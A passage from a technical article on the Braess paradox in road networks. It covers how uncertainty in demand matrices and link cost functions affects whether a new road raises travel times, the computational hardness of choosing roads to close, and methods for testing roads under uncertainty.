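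Milchtaich shows that no closure or entry fee can make everyone better off here, because each day is a separate choice between two beaches. For a day's equilibrium cost to fall after a fee goes up, every beach that people still visit would have to become less crowded, which is impossible if the number of visitors stays the same.

With one O/D pair, we can compare the examples under three definitions:

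| Example | Raising some costs would lower everyone's cost | Another flow would help everyone | Another flow would help some and harm none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braess's network at demand 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The two beaches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel roads with costs 1 and x | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in one column implies a "yes" in every column to its right. For example, if closing a road lowers the equilibrium cost, the flow after the closure was already possible before it. The Pareto definition therefore includes every case in which a closure helps, along with others in which the only remedy is to control or charge drivers. For a planner deciding whether to build a road, a positive result is weak evidence against the road, while a negative result is more useful because it rules out any benefit from closing one or more roads.

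With several O/D pairs, the Pareto definition can also miss cases that count under the definition adopted at the start. One is the earlier example based on Fisk's network, where opening a separate lane from a to b raised the cost from b to c from 102 to 103. No Pareto improvement on the new equilibrium exists:

1. To keep the cost from b to c at 103 or less, at most 3 units of the traffic from a to c can go through b.
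2. To keep the direct road from a to c at 107 or less, at most 17 of those 20 units can take it. Exactly 3 must therefore go through b.
3. The same reasoning fixes the split between the lane and the old road from a to b, at 3 units and 1 unit.

These are the equilibrium flows, so any other flow would make somebody worse off. Drivers from b to c lost a minute when the lane opened, but they can't get it back without harming someone else.

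### From one road to every set of roads

*Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) gives a measure, called Braess's ratio, of whether closing several roads together would help. For each network that remains after some closures, we divide each O/D pair's original cost by its new cost and keep the smallest result. Braess's ratio is the largest of the results we kept. It is above 1 only if some set of closures lowers the cost for every pair. For Braess's network at a demand of 6, it is 92/83, or about 1.11.

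Testing the closure of one road at a time can miss a set of roads that would reduce travel time if closed together. Suppose Braess's network has two identical roads from b to c, each of which always takes 10 minutes. At a demand of 6, the equilibrium travel time is about 93.6 minutes. Closing one of these two roads leaves the travel time unchanged, because its traffic moves to the other. Closing any one of the other four roads raises it to more than 110 minutes. But closing both roads from b to c lowers it to 83 minutes.

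According to Verbree and Cherukuri, a heuristic by Bagloee and colleagues (2014) first finds individual links that cause the paradox and then looks for the best set of those links to remove. If that description is accurate, the heuristic would miss this pair, because no link in this network causes the paradox on its own.

Checking every set of links avoids the problem but becomes impractical as the network grows. A network with 40 links has about 1.1 trillion sets. A computer that solved a million equilibria per second would need about 13 days to check them all. For a network with 60 links, it would need more than 36,000 years.

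### Roughgarden's hardness result

Roughgarden (2006), in *On the Severity of Braess's Paradox*, proved that finding which links to remove is NP-hard. If a fast method could solve this problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, then there would be fast methods for every problem in the large class NP, including many for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

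Fiorenza and Gorla (2026) state in *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* that it is NP-hard to decide whether removing links would lower the equilibrium cost, even when we know the network, every cost function and the total flow. Verbree and Cherukuri add that this is true even when all costs are affine.

Finding an approximately best set of links is also hard. With affine costs, the equilibrium cost is at most 4/3 of the lowest average cost of any flow. Closing roads can't reduce the equilibrium cost below that lowest average, because every flow that is possible after the closures was possible before them. Closures can therefore reduce the cost by at most a quarter. An example from Fiorenza and Gorla reaches this limit. It has the same layout as Braess's network, but links 1 and 5 cost x, links 2 and 4 cost 1, and the new road is free. At a demand of 1,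 trips cost 2 with the road and 1.5 without it.

Leaving every road open, which Roughgarden calls the "trivial algorithm", thus always gives a cost within a factor of 4/3 of the best possible. According to Park, Roughgarden proved that no fast method can guarantee a smaller factor for every network with affine costs, unless P = NP. If the cost functions only have to be nondecreasing, no fast method can guarantee a factor below n/2 for networks with n junctions.

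Despite these hardness results, a planner can still test a single road by solving only two equilibria. Testing every link in a 10,000-link network takes 10,001 equilibria, one for the full network and one with each link removed. A planner can also compare every combination of a few proposed roads. Five proposals give 32 combinations, and solving one equilibrium for each shows which is best. The hardness applies to methods that must work for every network, however large, when any set of links may close.

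The result of testing one road depends on which other roads are open. In the network with two identical roads from b to c, opening the first raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 93.6 minutes, and then opening the second changes nothing. If the first road is already open, a planner who tests only the second will correctly find that it does no harm, but won't discover that closing both would save everyone more than 10 minutes.

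## What goes wrong when demand is uncertain

All the tests so far assume that demand is known. Braess's network has only one O/D pair, but a city divided into 100 zones has 9,900, since each zone pairs with 99 others. Planners can't observe most of these demands directly, so they have to estimate them, and for a road that doesn't exist yet, they also have to forecast them.

### Estimating a traffic matrix

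Planners usually start with a model that uses figures such as population and car ownership to estimate how many trips begin in each zone. The model then divides those trips among destinations, with fewer going to distant ones. Planners adjust the resulting matrix of trips between zones so that the modelled flows agree better with traffic counts.

Each counted link provides one equation, because the traffic from all the origin-destination pairs that use the link must add up to the count. The unknowns are the demands, one for each pair, and there are far more of them than equations. The Chicago test network in *Calibrating demand models versus adjusting OD matrices with traffic counts* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) has 149,382 pairs and 2,950 links, so even a counter on every link would leave more than 146,000 demands undetermined. According to *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation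 with Structurally Constrained Data* (2026), infinitely many sets of demands fit the same link flows.

Boyles and colleagues point out that if trips can start and end at every junction, a matrix in which every trip covers a single link always fits the traffic counts perfectly. It is an absurd description of a city, but because real counts contain errors, it can fit them better than a realistic matrix does.

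In Braess's network, this ambiguity can reverse the verdict on the new road. Suppose counters record 1 unit of traffic on each of the four old links. The traffic could be 2 units going from a to d, or it could be four groups of local drivers, with 1 unit on each link:

| Matrix | Trip | Demand | Cost without the road | Cost with the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through traffic | a to d | 2 | 61 | 52 |
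| Local traffic | a to b | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| | b to d | 1 | 51 | 32 |
| | a to c | 1 | 51 | 32 |
| | c to d | 1 | 10 | 20 |

With through traffic, every driver saves 9 minutes. With local traffic, half the drivers save 19 minutes and the other half lose 10, which is a Braess paradox under the definition adopted at the start. Counting traffic again after the road opens doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both demand matrices then produce flows of 2 units on links 1, 3 and 5 and none on the other two.

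Li and colleagues tested how well traffic counts recover a demand matrix by simulating traffic from matrices they knew. They compared three methods: one adjusts every entry separately, one adjusts factors for each origin and destination, and one adjusts only five coefficients of a demand model. Adjusting every entry gave the closest fit to the counts in 65 of 66 test conditions, but the least accurate matrix in 45 of them.

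One Chicago test adjusted every entry in the demand matrix to fit traffic counts from 218 links. This reduced the typical error on those links from about 37% of average traffic to under 2%, but made the matrix slightly less accurate. Its overlap with the true matrix fell from 0.839 to 0.831, on a scale where 1 means that the two are identical.

The five-coefficient model scored 0.981 in the same test, but the simulated travellers followed the model's own assumptions. When Li and colleagues made travellers' sensitivity to distance differ between zones and gave some pairs of zones extra trips that the model couldn't explain, it scored 0.571, below the starting matrix's 0.591. A planner with real counts doesn't know which case applies, so Li and colleagues recommend checking the matrix against other evidence, such as travel surveys.

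Phone data help, but they don't remove the ambiguity. *Origin-Destination Travel Demand Estimation* (2025) starts from Google Maps data on how many vehicles travel between each pair of motorway ramps. The data cover only a sample of vehicles, so the method multiplies every count by the single factor that best reproduces observed travel times. This assumes the sample includes the same share of drivers everywhere.

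### How accurate forecasts are

The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020) compares traffic forecasts with actual traffic. Its data cover 1,291 projects in six US states and four European countries. Traffic was 5.6% below forecast on average, and the average absolute error was 17.3%. Traffic was at least 37.6% below forecast in 5% of projects and at least 36.9% above forecast in another 5%. Average errors ranged from 13.7% at the most accurate agencies to 32% at the least accurate. Many of the projects were routine resurfacing, and forecasts for projects that added capacity were less accurate.

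*Inaccuracy in Traffic Forecasts*, an older international study, also found large errors. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, and a quarter by more than 40%. In its *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet*, National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and major roads, lists recessions and the COVID-19 pandemic among the reasons traffic falls short of forecasts. Many of the projects it is evaluating in 2026 relied on national growth forecasts that the government replaced in 2022.

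These errors matter more when the forecast is near either end of the range of demand in which the road is harmful. In Braess's network, that range is 2.58 to 8.89. If the forecast is 6, actual demand could be 57% lower or 48% higher before the road stopped being harmful. If the forecast is 3, the road becomes helpful once demand is 14% lower, while at a forecast of 8 it has no effect once demand is 11% higher.

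The accuracy figures also compare traffic on particular roads, not demand between pairs of zones. A road can carry the forecast traffic even if the demand matrix is badly wrong, because errors for different pairs can cancel out. Traffic on a new road also doesn't always rise with demand. In Braess's network, a forecast demand of 6 puts 2 units on the new road. If only 1 unit uses it, demand could be 1, and the road saves everyone 24.5 minutes. Demand could also be 7.44, with most drivers back on the old routes, and then the road adds 4.5 minutes to everyone's trip.

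### Averages that disagree

Suppose a planner knows the costs in Braess's network exactly but expects demand to be either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The new road saves each driver 9 minutes at a demand of 2 and costs each driver 9 minutes at a demand of 6. We can summarise this in three ways:

| Calculation | Change in travel time |
|---|---|
| Average over days | 0 |
| Average over travellers | +4.5 |
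| Change at the mean demand of 4 | +15.2 |

An average over travellers counts a busy day three times as much as a quiet one, because three times as many people travel, while an average over days counts them equally. The road reduces total travel time by 18 on a quiet day and increases it by 54 on a busy one, an average increase of 18 per day.

If busy days make up between 25% and 50% of all days, the average over days shows a saving but the average over travellers shows a loss. The average over travellers is usually the better guide for a decision about the road, because it counts every trip equally.

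The third figure is wrong as a forecast because demand never equals its mean of 4. It is so high because the harm is greatest at a demand of 3.64, between the two values that occur. Using the mean would work if the change in cost were linear in demand, but in this network it rises to a peak and then falls.

Testing a road only at mean demand can therefore show harm where there is none. If demand is either 1 or 10, the road saves 24.5 minutes on quiet days and has no effect on busy ones, but at the mean demand of 5.5 it would add about 10.6 minutes. Testing at the mean can also miss real harm. If demand is either 6 or 14, the test at the mean of 10 shows no effect, although the road adds 9 minutes to every trip on half of all days.

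The averages also depend on whether drivers know each day's demand. So far, we have assumed that they do and choose their routes accordingly. Suppose instead that each driver always takes the same route, and that a random third of the drivers travel on quiet days. A driver's trips are then three times as likely to fall on a busy day, so the average demand over those trips is 5. Because the costs are affine, drivers settle into the pattern they would follow if demand were always 5. The road then adds about 12.1 minutes to the average trip, instead of 4.5.

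### Traffic between other places

A planner might know the demand from a to d exactly and still misjudge whether the paradox occurs, because of traffic between other places. If that traffic's volume and route stay the same, it acts as a fixed delay. For example, one unforeseen unit on each of the steep links (1 and 5) slows each link by 10 minutes before any driver from a to d arrives.

The new route uses both steep links and each old route uses only one, so the fixed cost saved by taking the new road falls from 40 to 30. By Zverovich and Avineri's formula for steep links with a fixed cost, both ends of the harmful range then fall by a quarter, from 2.58–8.89 to 1.94–6.67.

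| Demand from a to d | Change with no other traffic | Change with one other unit on each steep link |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | −5.9 | +4.1 |
| 5 | +12.1 | +5.2 |
| 7 | +5.9 | 0 |

At a demand of 7, the unforeseen traffic makes the paradox disappear. Without the road, the trip from a to d takes 98.5 minutes, while the new route would take 100 even if nobody used it. At a demand of 2.2, the same unforeseen traffic makes the road harmful when it would otherwise have helped.

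This range covers only drivers from a to d. If the other traffic is local drivers going from a to b and from c to d, the road slows them down at every demand below 6.67, because it puts more traffic on the steep links. At a demand of 1.5, for example, drivers from a to d save 6.75 minutes and the local drivers lose 7.5 minutes. Under the definition adopted at the start, the paradox therefore occurs even at demands below 1.94.

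In a city, the other drivers may also change their routes when the new road opens. The planner then can't treat their traffic as fixed and has to solve for everyone's routes together. To judge a road's effect on one O/D pair in a city with 100 zones, the planner may need the demands of the other 9,899 pairs as well.

### Demand that changes during the day

Demand also varies from hour to hour, even when the planner can predict it perfectly. Nagurney and colleagues model rising demand with an evolutionary variational inequality, which extends Dafermos's description of equilibrium to a whole period. They developed the model for internet traffic and assume that demand over time is known.

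Suppose demand in Braess's network rises steadily from zero to 10 during a morning rush. A planner who tests only peak demand finds that the new road has no effect, while one who tests the mean demand of 5 finds that it adds 12.1 minutes to each trip. Averaged over time, the change in travel time is exactly zero because the early savings cancel the later harm, as Verbree and Cherukuri's result about areas implies. But more people travel later, so the road adds about 4.3 minutes to the average traveller's trip.

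If the city could predict demand this well, it could build the road, open it while demand was below 2.58, and close it for the rest of the rush.

The model treats each moment separately, so congestion at 8:00 doesn't delay anyone who sets out at 8:15. Real queues take time to clear, so the effect of a road can depend on earlier demand as well as current demand. *Investigating Braess' Paradox with Time-Dependent Queues* models such queues on Braess's network to test whether the simpler model's results still hold.

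### Demand that responds to cost

People may also travel less when trips take longer. *A Spatial Price Network Equilibrium Paradox* (Nagurney et al., 2026) credits Hallefjord and colleagues (1994) with the first version of the Braess paradox that allows for this. In that version, a new road slightly raised the cost of travel, and demand fell.

In Levinson's main example, the new road raises the cost from 70.14 to 80. If demand had stayed at 3.66, the cost would have risen to about 86.4, so the drop in demand removes roughly 40% of the increase. Total travel time rises by less than 4%, but that figure understates the harm because it leaves out the people who gave up their trips.

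Levinson also proves that if demand falls as cost rises, a new road that raises the equilibrium cost must reduce demand. The study's 143 demand curves combine 13 values for the cost at which nobody travels, from 90 to 270, with 11 values for how steeply the acceptable cost falls as trips increase. The road raises the cost for 97 of the curves, or 68%. Because the curves are evenly spaced on a grid and some may be much more likely than others, this share is not the probability of harm.

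For a single origin-destination pair, whether a new road causes the paradox depends only on demand without the road. But that demand is hard to check once the road is open, because nobody can count the trips people would have made without it.

A demand curve for a single pair also leaves out some of the ways people respond. The transport consultancy Veitch Lister points out that when a city adds road capacity, people may move trips back to the peak from other times of day, switch to driving from public transport, walking or cycling, or choose other destinations. Choosing another destination moves demand to a different entry in the traffic matrix. The consultancy argues that these responses, not the Braess paradox, explain why new roads generate traffic.

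The upper limit of the range from 2.58 to 8.89 is more than three times the lower one, so a forecast near the middle could be wrong by half in either direction without leaving the range. Veitch Lister nevertheless considers this range "very narrow". The consultancy also thinks a realistic steep slope would be two or three times the gentle one, not ten times. With slopes of 3 and 1, the range would be even wider, from 8 to 40, but the largest possible increase would fall from 16.4 minutes to 10.

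### Testing many possible demands

A planner can test many demands instead of one, since each test requires computing only two equilibria, but first needs a plausible range of demand. Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021) show in *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy* how to use the errors of past forecasts to estimate a range of likely traffic for a new one. This is better than guessing, but the range describes traffic on roads, so the planner still has to work out which demand matrices could produce that traffic.

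Testing only the ends of the demand range can miss harm in between. In Braess's network, the road saves 9 minutes at a demand of 2 and has no effect at 10, but it lengthens trips at some demands between them. Testing more values is easy with a single O/D pair, but with 9,900 pairs, testing every combination of just a low, a middle and a high value for each would require 3^9,900 matrices, a number with 4,724 digits.

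One shortcut is to raise or lower the whole demand matrix by the same percentage. This covers a general rise or fall in travel, but not trips forecast in the wrong places. Suppose the forecast for Braess's network is 7 units from a to d and nothing else. Changing it by up to 20% gives demands between 5.6 and 8.4, and the road does harm at all of them. One unforeseen unit on each steep link would remove the harm, but scaling can't produce that traffic because its forecast is zero.

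A better approach is to draw demand matrices at random and test each one. If 300 matrices all give the same result, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the possible matrices would give a different one. This requires computing only 600 equilibria, but it also requires a probability distribution for the whole matrix, including whether errors for different origin-destination pairs are correlated. If a recession reduces all demands at once but the planner draws each one independently, most of the errors will cancel out and the sample will make the result look more certain than it is.

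Without probabilities, the planner could check whether the conclusion about the road is the same for every matrix that fits the counts. *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data* approximates the set of such matrices with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each O/D pair. If the road helped every pair under every matrix in the set, the planner wouldn't need to know which matrix was correct. But the counts may not be enough to determine whether the road helps. With 1 unit on every old link in Braess's network, the set includes both a matrix of through traffic, which gains from the road, and a matrix of local traffic, part of which loses.

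When the paradox occurs under some sampled demand matrices but not others, the planner needs to record how much each origin-destination pair's travel cost changes and how many people make the trip under each matrix. Counting the matrices that produce the paradox isn't enough, because a road that adds one minute under most matrices but saves 20 under the rest may still be worth building. The recorded changes still depend on the accuracy of the cost functions, unless the sample varies those too.

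## What goes wrong when the cost functions are uncertain

A planner who knew every demand exactly would still need each link's cost function. The slopes matter most, because they determine how much the new road's traffic delays drivers on the old routes. Planners rarely measure slopes directly, and small errors in them can change whether a new road is predicted to shorten or lengthen travel times.

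### The standard curve

Most planners start from a curve that the US Bureau of Public Roads (BPR) recommended in 1964. It gives the travel time on a link with flow x as

**t₀(1 + α(x/u)^β),**

where t₀ is the travel time on the empty link, u is the link's capacity, and α and β control how quickly delay grows. Boyles and colleagues explain that the curve needs very little data. Planners can divide the link's length by its speed limit to get t₀, multiply the number of lanes by a standard value to get u, and set α to 0.15 and β to 4. None of these numbers comes from observing traffic on the road itself.

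Other researchers recommend different values. For motorways, Boyles and colleagues list α = 0.83 and β = 5.5 from Horowitz (1991), and α = 0.20 and β = 10 from Dowling and colleagues (1997). Park quotes 0.88 and 9.8. The standard 0.15 and 4 also have to go with a "practical capacity" about 20% below the true one. Here is what each choice implies for a motorway at 80% of its true capacity, if the trip takes 100 seconds on an empty road:

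| Values | Travel time | Extra seconds if flow rises by 1% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 115 | 0.75 |
| Horowitz | 124 | 1.67 |
| Dowling and colleagues | 102 | 0.27 |
| Quoted by Park | 110 | 1.21 |

The travel times differ by about a fifth, but the slopes differ by a factor of six.

### Why slopes are hard to observe

Planners can also fit the curve to data when they have it. *Detecting Braess Routes* (2021) fits α and β for a Maryland road network to speeds from a traffic simulator, because historical data were missing. *Congestion Reduction in EV Charger Placement Using Traffic Equilibrium Models* (2025) fits all four parameters to delays simulated on each link at a range of flows.

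A simulator can test any amount of traffic on a road, but a real road mostly operates near its usual flow. Suppose a planner observes link 1 in Braess's network before the new road opens. Its flow varies between 2.9 and 3.1, and its travel time between 29 and 31 minutes. If each of those two times could be off by half a minute, the slope of the link's cost function could be anything from 5 to 15.

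Knowing that the empty link takes no time helps only if the cost function is a straight line. The functions 10x and (10/27)x⁴ both give zero on an empty link and 30 minutes at a flow of 3, but their slopes there are 10 and 40. At a flow of 4, they give 40 minutes and about 95 minutes.

A proposed road has no traffic to observe, so its cost function cannot be measured. If the cost function of the new road in Braess's network turned out to have a slope of 2 instead of 1, the road would add 9.5 minutes to each trip at a demand of 3, instead of 6.5. At a demand of 6, it would add 7.8 minutes instead of 9, because fewer drivers would use it.

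### Learning costs from traffic counts

Traffic counts are easier to get than travel times at many different flows, so researchers have tried to infer cost functions from them. *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization* (2013) assumes that every link's cost is its free-flow time multiplied by the same function of the ratio of flow to capacity. It then estimates the function that brings the observed flows as close as possible to an equilibrium. Counts from the same network at different times of day serve as separate observations.

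Later work changed the method's assumptions. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2016) assumes that the traffic matrix is known, and it accepts approximate equilibria because counts contain errors. *Joint Estimation of OD Demands and Cost Functions in Transportation Networks* (2019) estimates demands and costs together, and finds that combining observations of several networks gives a more stable cost function. Estimating costs can be worthwhile because assumed cost functions can predict new data poorly, as the review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) warns.

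But many different cost functions can produce the same flows. Before the new road opens in Braess's network, traffic splits evenly between P1 and P2 whatever the slopes are, because the two routes have identical costs. The slopes therefore couldn't be estimated even from perfect counts at every level of demand. Multiplying all costs by the same number doesn't change the flows either. *Data-Driven Estimation of Travel Latency Cost Functions via Inverse Optimization* (2017) resolves this ambiguity of scale by setting the common function to 1 on an empty road, so that the free-flow times fix the scale.

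Cost functions calibrated to match known flows can still have large errors in their parameters. In *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer*, Lee, Kim and Sohn (2026) connected a language model to traffic software and had it calibrate BPR curves for Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 76 links. They chose the true α and β for each link, computed the equilibrium, and supplied the exact flows on 58 congested links. The calibrated model reproduced those flows with an average error of 0.057%, but its values of α were off by an average of 70.2% and its values of β by 20.1%.

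With 152 unknown parameters and 58 counts, many combinations of parameter values fit the counts. Lee and colleagues drew the true values from distributions centred on 0.15 and 4, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5. The fitted values had typical (root-mean-square) errors of 0.135 and almost 1, so using 0.15 and 4 for every link would probably have been more accurate. The search started from values around 0.30 and 5 and could match the counts without reaching the true values. This was also an easy case, since the demands were known and the counts contained no errors.

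### Two changes of verdict

In Braess's network, the formula from Pas and Principio shows how accurately a slope must be known. With a slope of 10 on links 1 and 5, the added road increases travel time at demands between 2.58 and 8.89.

Suppose demand is 8 and the true steep slope is 11.5. The upper end of the demand range is then 80/10.5, or 7.62, so nobody uses the new road and it has no effect. A planner who used a slope of 10 would have predicted that the road would raise travel time from 94 to 96.8 minutes. The predicted harm disappears once the slope reaches 11, only 10% above the planner's value.

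At a demand of 2.5, an even smaller error in the slope is enough to reverse the road's predicted effect. With a slope of 10, the road shortens each trip from 63.75 minutes to 62.5. With a slope of 10.5, the paradox begins at a demand of 2.46, so the road lengthens each trip from about 64.4 minutes to 65.

### How much the errors matter

These changes of verdict matter less than they seem to, because they happen where the road makes almost no difference to travel times. Cardoso, Venturato and Walpen (2025), in *Learning from user's behaviour of some well-known congested traffic networks*, note that equilibrium flows change continuously with the parameters of the cost functions, so travel times do not jump when the verdict changes. At a demand of 8, a slope of 10.9 still gives a "harm" verdict, but the road adds less than 0.3 minutes. At a demand of 2.5, a planner would probably reject a road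 that saves 1.25 minutes as well as one that adds 0.6 minutes, since neither is likely to justify its construction cost.

The same is true when the steep and gentle slopes are close together, because with all three routes in use, each unit of flow on the new road adds only half the difference between the slopes to everyone's trip. If the gentle slope were 9, each unit would add half a minute instead of 4.5 minutes. At a demand of 6, the road would then lengthen trips of around 110 minutes by 1 minute, but if the gentle slope were 11, it would shorten them by 1 minute.

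Errors cost more at demands between about 2 and 3.6, where nearly everyone takes the new road. There the effect of the road goes from a saving of 9 minutes to a loss of about 16, which is 15.5 minutes for each unit of demand. The effect of a 10% error in the steep slope also depends on demand:

| Demand | Change with slope 9 | With slope 10 | With slope 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12 | −9 | −6 |
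| 2.5 | −5 | −1.25 | +2.5 |
| 3 | +2 | +6.5 | +11 |
| 6 | +10.7 | +9 | +7.1 |
| 8 | +5.3 | +2.8 | 0 |

At a demand of 3, the paradox occurs in all three columns, but the harm in the last is more than five times the harm in the first. A planner who checked only whether the paradox occurs would miss the more harmful error.

When demand is low, a steeper slope makes the new road more harmful, because everyone drives over both steep links and every trip on the new route takes longer. When demand is higher, a steeper slope also leads more drivers to return to the old routes, which makes the new road less harmful.

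### Curved costs

All of these calculations use affine costs. Zverovich and Avineri defend these as a common approximation, but they do not analyze curved functions. We can see the effect of a curve by replacing 10x on links 1 and 5 with (10/27)x⁴, which gives the same travel time at a flow of 3.

| Demand | Change with straight lines | Change with curves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −27.5 |
| 3 | +6.5 | +19.6 |
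| 6 | +9 | +11.9 |
| 8 | +2.8 | 0 |

The harmful range shrinks to between 2.71 and 6.58, but the largest increase doubles to about 33 minutes. This exceeds the limit under affine costs, where the increase was always less than half of the 40 minutes of fixed travel time that the new road saves.

An affine formula can still work if its slope is right for the relevant flows. At a demand of 6, the curve has a slope of 40 at the flow the planner observes before the road opens. The straight line with that slope predicts an increase of 11.8 minutes, close to the true 11.9, because the flow on link 1 only rises from 3 to about 3.27.

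At a demand of 3, the same method fails. Link 1 carries 1.5 units before the road opens, and the slope of its cost function at that flow is 5. A planner who measured that slope perfectly would predict a saving of 21.6 minutes. But everyone moves to the new route, the flow on link 1 doubles, and each trip gets 19.6 minutes longer. The prediction is wrong because the planner measured the slope at the flow before the road opened, not the flow after.

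### Other models of traffic and drivers

Park uses a model called stable dynamics, which has no cost functions. As in the earlier three-junction example, a road keeps its free-flow time until it is full, and then the equilibrium conditions determine its travel time. Planners therefore don't have to recalibrate cost functions when a road changes, a job that Park describes as often long and expensive. Park also acknowledges that the model's central premise is unproven.

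The formulas from the earlier sections can't be used in a model where a link's cost has zero slope until the link fills up. Park's method for detecting the paradox can't use conventional cost functions either.

The model also weakens the argument that wrong verdicts do little harm. Suppose links 1 and 5 in Braess's layout each take 10 minutes and can carry 4 units, links 2 and 4 each take 50 minutes, and the new road takes 10. Only the limits on links 1 and 5 matter. Without the new road, trips take 60 minutes at any demand below 8. With it, trips take 30 minutes as long as demand is below 4, because everyone fits on the new route. Just above 4, some drivers have to use the old routes. All three routes must then take the same time, which happens only when links 1 and 5 each take 40 minutes. Every trip then takes 90 minutes, so after a tiny increase in demand, the new road makes trips 30 minutes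 longer instead of 30 minutes shorter.

Real roads don't switch this abruptly, but a BPR curve with an exponent near 10 comes much closer than a straight line.

The effect of a new road also depends on how drivers choose routes. Moreira and Zverovich describe a study by Di and colleagues (2014) in which drivers accept any route that is close enough to the quickest. At a demand of 8 in Braess's network, an empty P3 is 4 minutes quicker than the old routes. If drivers ignore differences of less than 5 minutes, they may all keep their old routes, and the road has no effect. They may also settle into the usual equilibrium, where each trip takes 2.8 minutes longer than before. In that case, even exact demands and costs don't determine whether the road makes trips longer.

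The available data may not determine how strongly drivers respond to travel time when they choose a route. Hong and Kim (2026), in *Learning Behavioral Parameters of Network Equilibrium Models from Aggregate Mobility Data*, modeled commuting in Los Angeles County with 1.2 million routes. Commuting flows, shares of each travel mode and traffic counts don't identify this parameter by themselves, so Hong and Kim chose its value by testing how well the model predicted held-back data.

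Some models replace cost functions with individual vehicles. *Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies* (2018) simulates particles that move along roads at random and block those behind them. An earlier version of the model produced the paradox at densities between about 0.1 and 0.3. With fixed route choices, similar behaviour appeared in almost every case with a density above about 0.1.

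### Varying costs and demands together

A planner who tests many possible demands can vary the cost functions at the same time. This gives a range of possible changes in travel cost instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose the steep slope in Braess's network could be anywhere from 9 to 11. If demand is between 5 and 7, the new road adds between 3.6 and 13.3 minutes to each trip, so the planner can reject it without better data. If demand is between 2.5 and 3.5, the road's effect ranges from saving 5 minutes per trip to adding 16.7, so better data would be valuable.

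The combinations have to be consistent with what the planner has observed. Suppose the planner knows that link 1 takes 30 minutes before the road opens, and estimates its slope by dividing that time by the traffic count. If the count is 10% too high, the estimated slope is about 9% too low. High demands therefore go with low slopes:

| Demand | Steep slope | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 11.1 | +9.1 |
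| 6 | 10 | +9.0 |
| 6.6 | 9.1 | +8.9 |

The two errors almost cancel, because changing the flow and the slope in opposite proportions is nearly the same as changing the unit of traffic. A planner who varied demand and slope independently would also include a demand of 5.4 with a slope of 9.1, and a demand of 6.6 with a slope of 11.1. The range would run from 4.8 to 12.1 minutes, which greatly overstates the uncertainty.

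The planner also needs probabilities to get a distribution instead of a range, and the result can depend heavily on them. Moreira and Zverovich drew random cost parameters for a version of Braess's network. Changing only the distributions of two scaling parameters raised the estimated chance that the paradox could occur from 0.03% to 1.6%.

*Sensitivity analysis of the perturbed utility stochastic traffic equilibrium* uses derivatives to convert uncertainty about parameters into uncertainty about travel times. This approximation can go wrong when the set of used routes changes. At a demand of 8 in Braess's network, extrapolating from the derivative at a slope of 10 gives a saving of 1.2 minutes from the added road at a slope of 11.5, but the road would actually save nothing because nobody would use it.

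When a scheme changes total travel cost only slightly, the equilibria have to be calculated very accurately. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Certified benefit intervals for network changes under user equilibrium*, checked 55 road schemes with a common stopping rule, which ends the calculation when total travel time is within 0.01% of what it would be if everyone took the quickest route at current travel times. For 25 of them, the estimated benefit was less accurate than required. Their method calculates an interval guaranteed to contain the model's true benefit. In a test on 72 schemes in Chicago and Philadelphia, it established whether the scheme helped or harmed in 62 cases. The other ten schemes all changed total travel cost by less than 0.001%. The guarantee covers only errors in the calculation, so a planner still has to vary the demands and cost functions.

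### Designing for the worst case

Robust optimisation avoids probabilities by looking for the worst outcome within a set of possible inputs. Beck, Giancola and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles*, search for the demands that cause the most congestion once drivers have settled into an equilibrium. Some of their sets limit the total departure from forecast demand, so that not all origin-destination pairs can reach their maximum at once. On Sioux Falls and other test networks, larger sets typically took more computation. The difficulty of the problem depended more on whether costs were linear, quadratic or BPR than on which congestion measure was used.

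Beck and colleagues study existing networks. Comparing the worst case with a new road to the worst case without it isn't a reliable way to judge the road. If demand in Braess's network could be anything from 2 to 10, the longest trips occur at 10 and take 105 minutes with or without the road, even though the road makes trips longer at most of the demands in between.

The simpler approach of assuming that every road is as slow as it could plausibly be doesn't work for the Braess paradox, because slower roads can make the new route less attractive. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) shows that this assumption does give the robust solution for a fleet-planning problem in which each travel time lies within a known interval. But at a demand of 8, with a steep slope somewhere between 9 and 11.5, the new road has no effect at the highest slope and adds 5.3 minutes at the lowest, which is the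 worst case.

To find the worst case, a planner therefore has to compare both networks under the same demand and costs and search for the largest increase in travel time. With demand between 2 and 10 and a steep slope between 9 and 11.5, the largest increase is 16.8 minutes, at a demand of 3.2 and a slope of 11.5. Testing only the extreme values would miss it, as it would when only demand is uncertain.

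## What the shape of the network settles without any data

The conditions in the earlier sections test for the paradox at particular costs, and most also require the demand. A planner who trusts neither can instead ask whether some combination of costs and demand could produce the paradox on this layout. The answer depends only on which junctions the roads connect, so errors in the cost or demand estimates can't affect it.

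In the 2006 paper on the paradox's severity, Roughgarden asked which network layouts are vulnerable to it. A layout is vulnerable if, for some demand and some cost functions, closing links lowers the equilibrium cost. The cost functions can have any shape, as long as they have no jumps and never fall as flow rises. Milchtaich answered the question for two-way networks with one origin-destination pair in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*.

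### Series-parallel networks

The answer depends on whether the network is series-parallel, meaning that we can build it from single links by joining pieces end to end (in series) or side by side (in parallel). To check a layout, we run the construction backwards, using two rules as often as possible:

- If two links connect the same two junctions, replace them with one.
- If only two links meet at a junction, and it is neither the origin nor the destination, replace them with one link that skips the junction.

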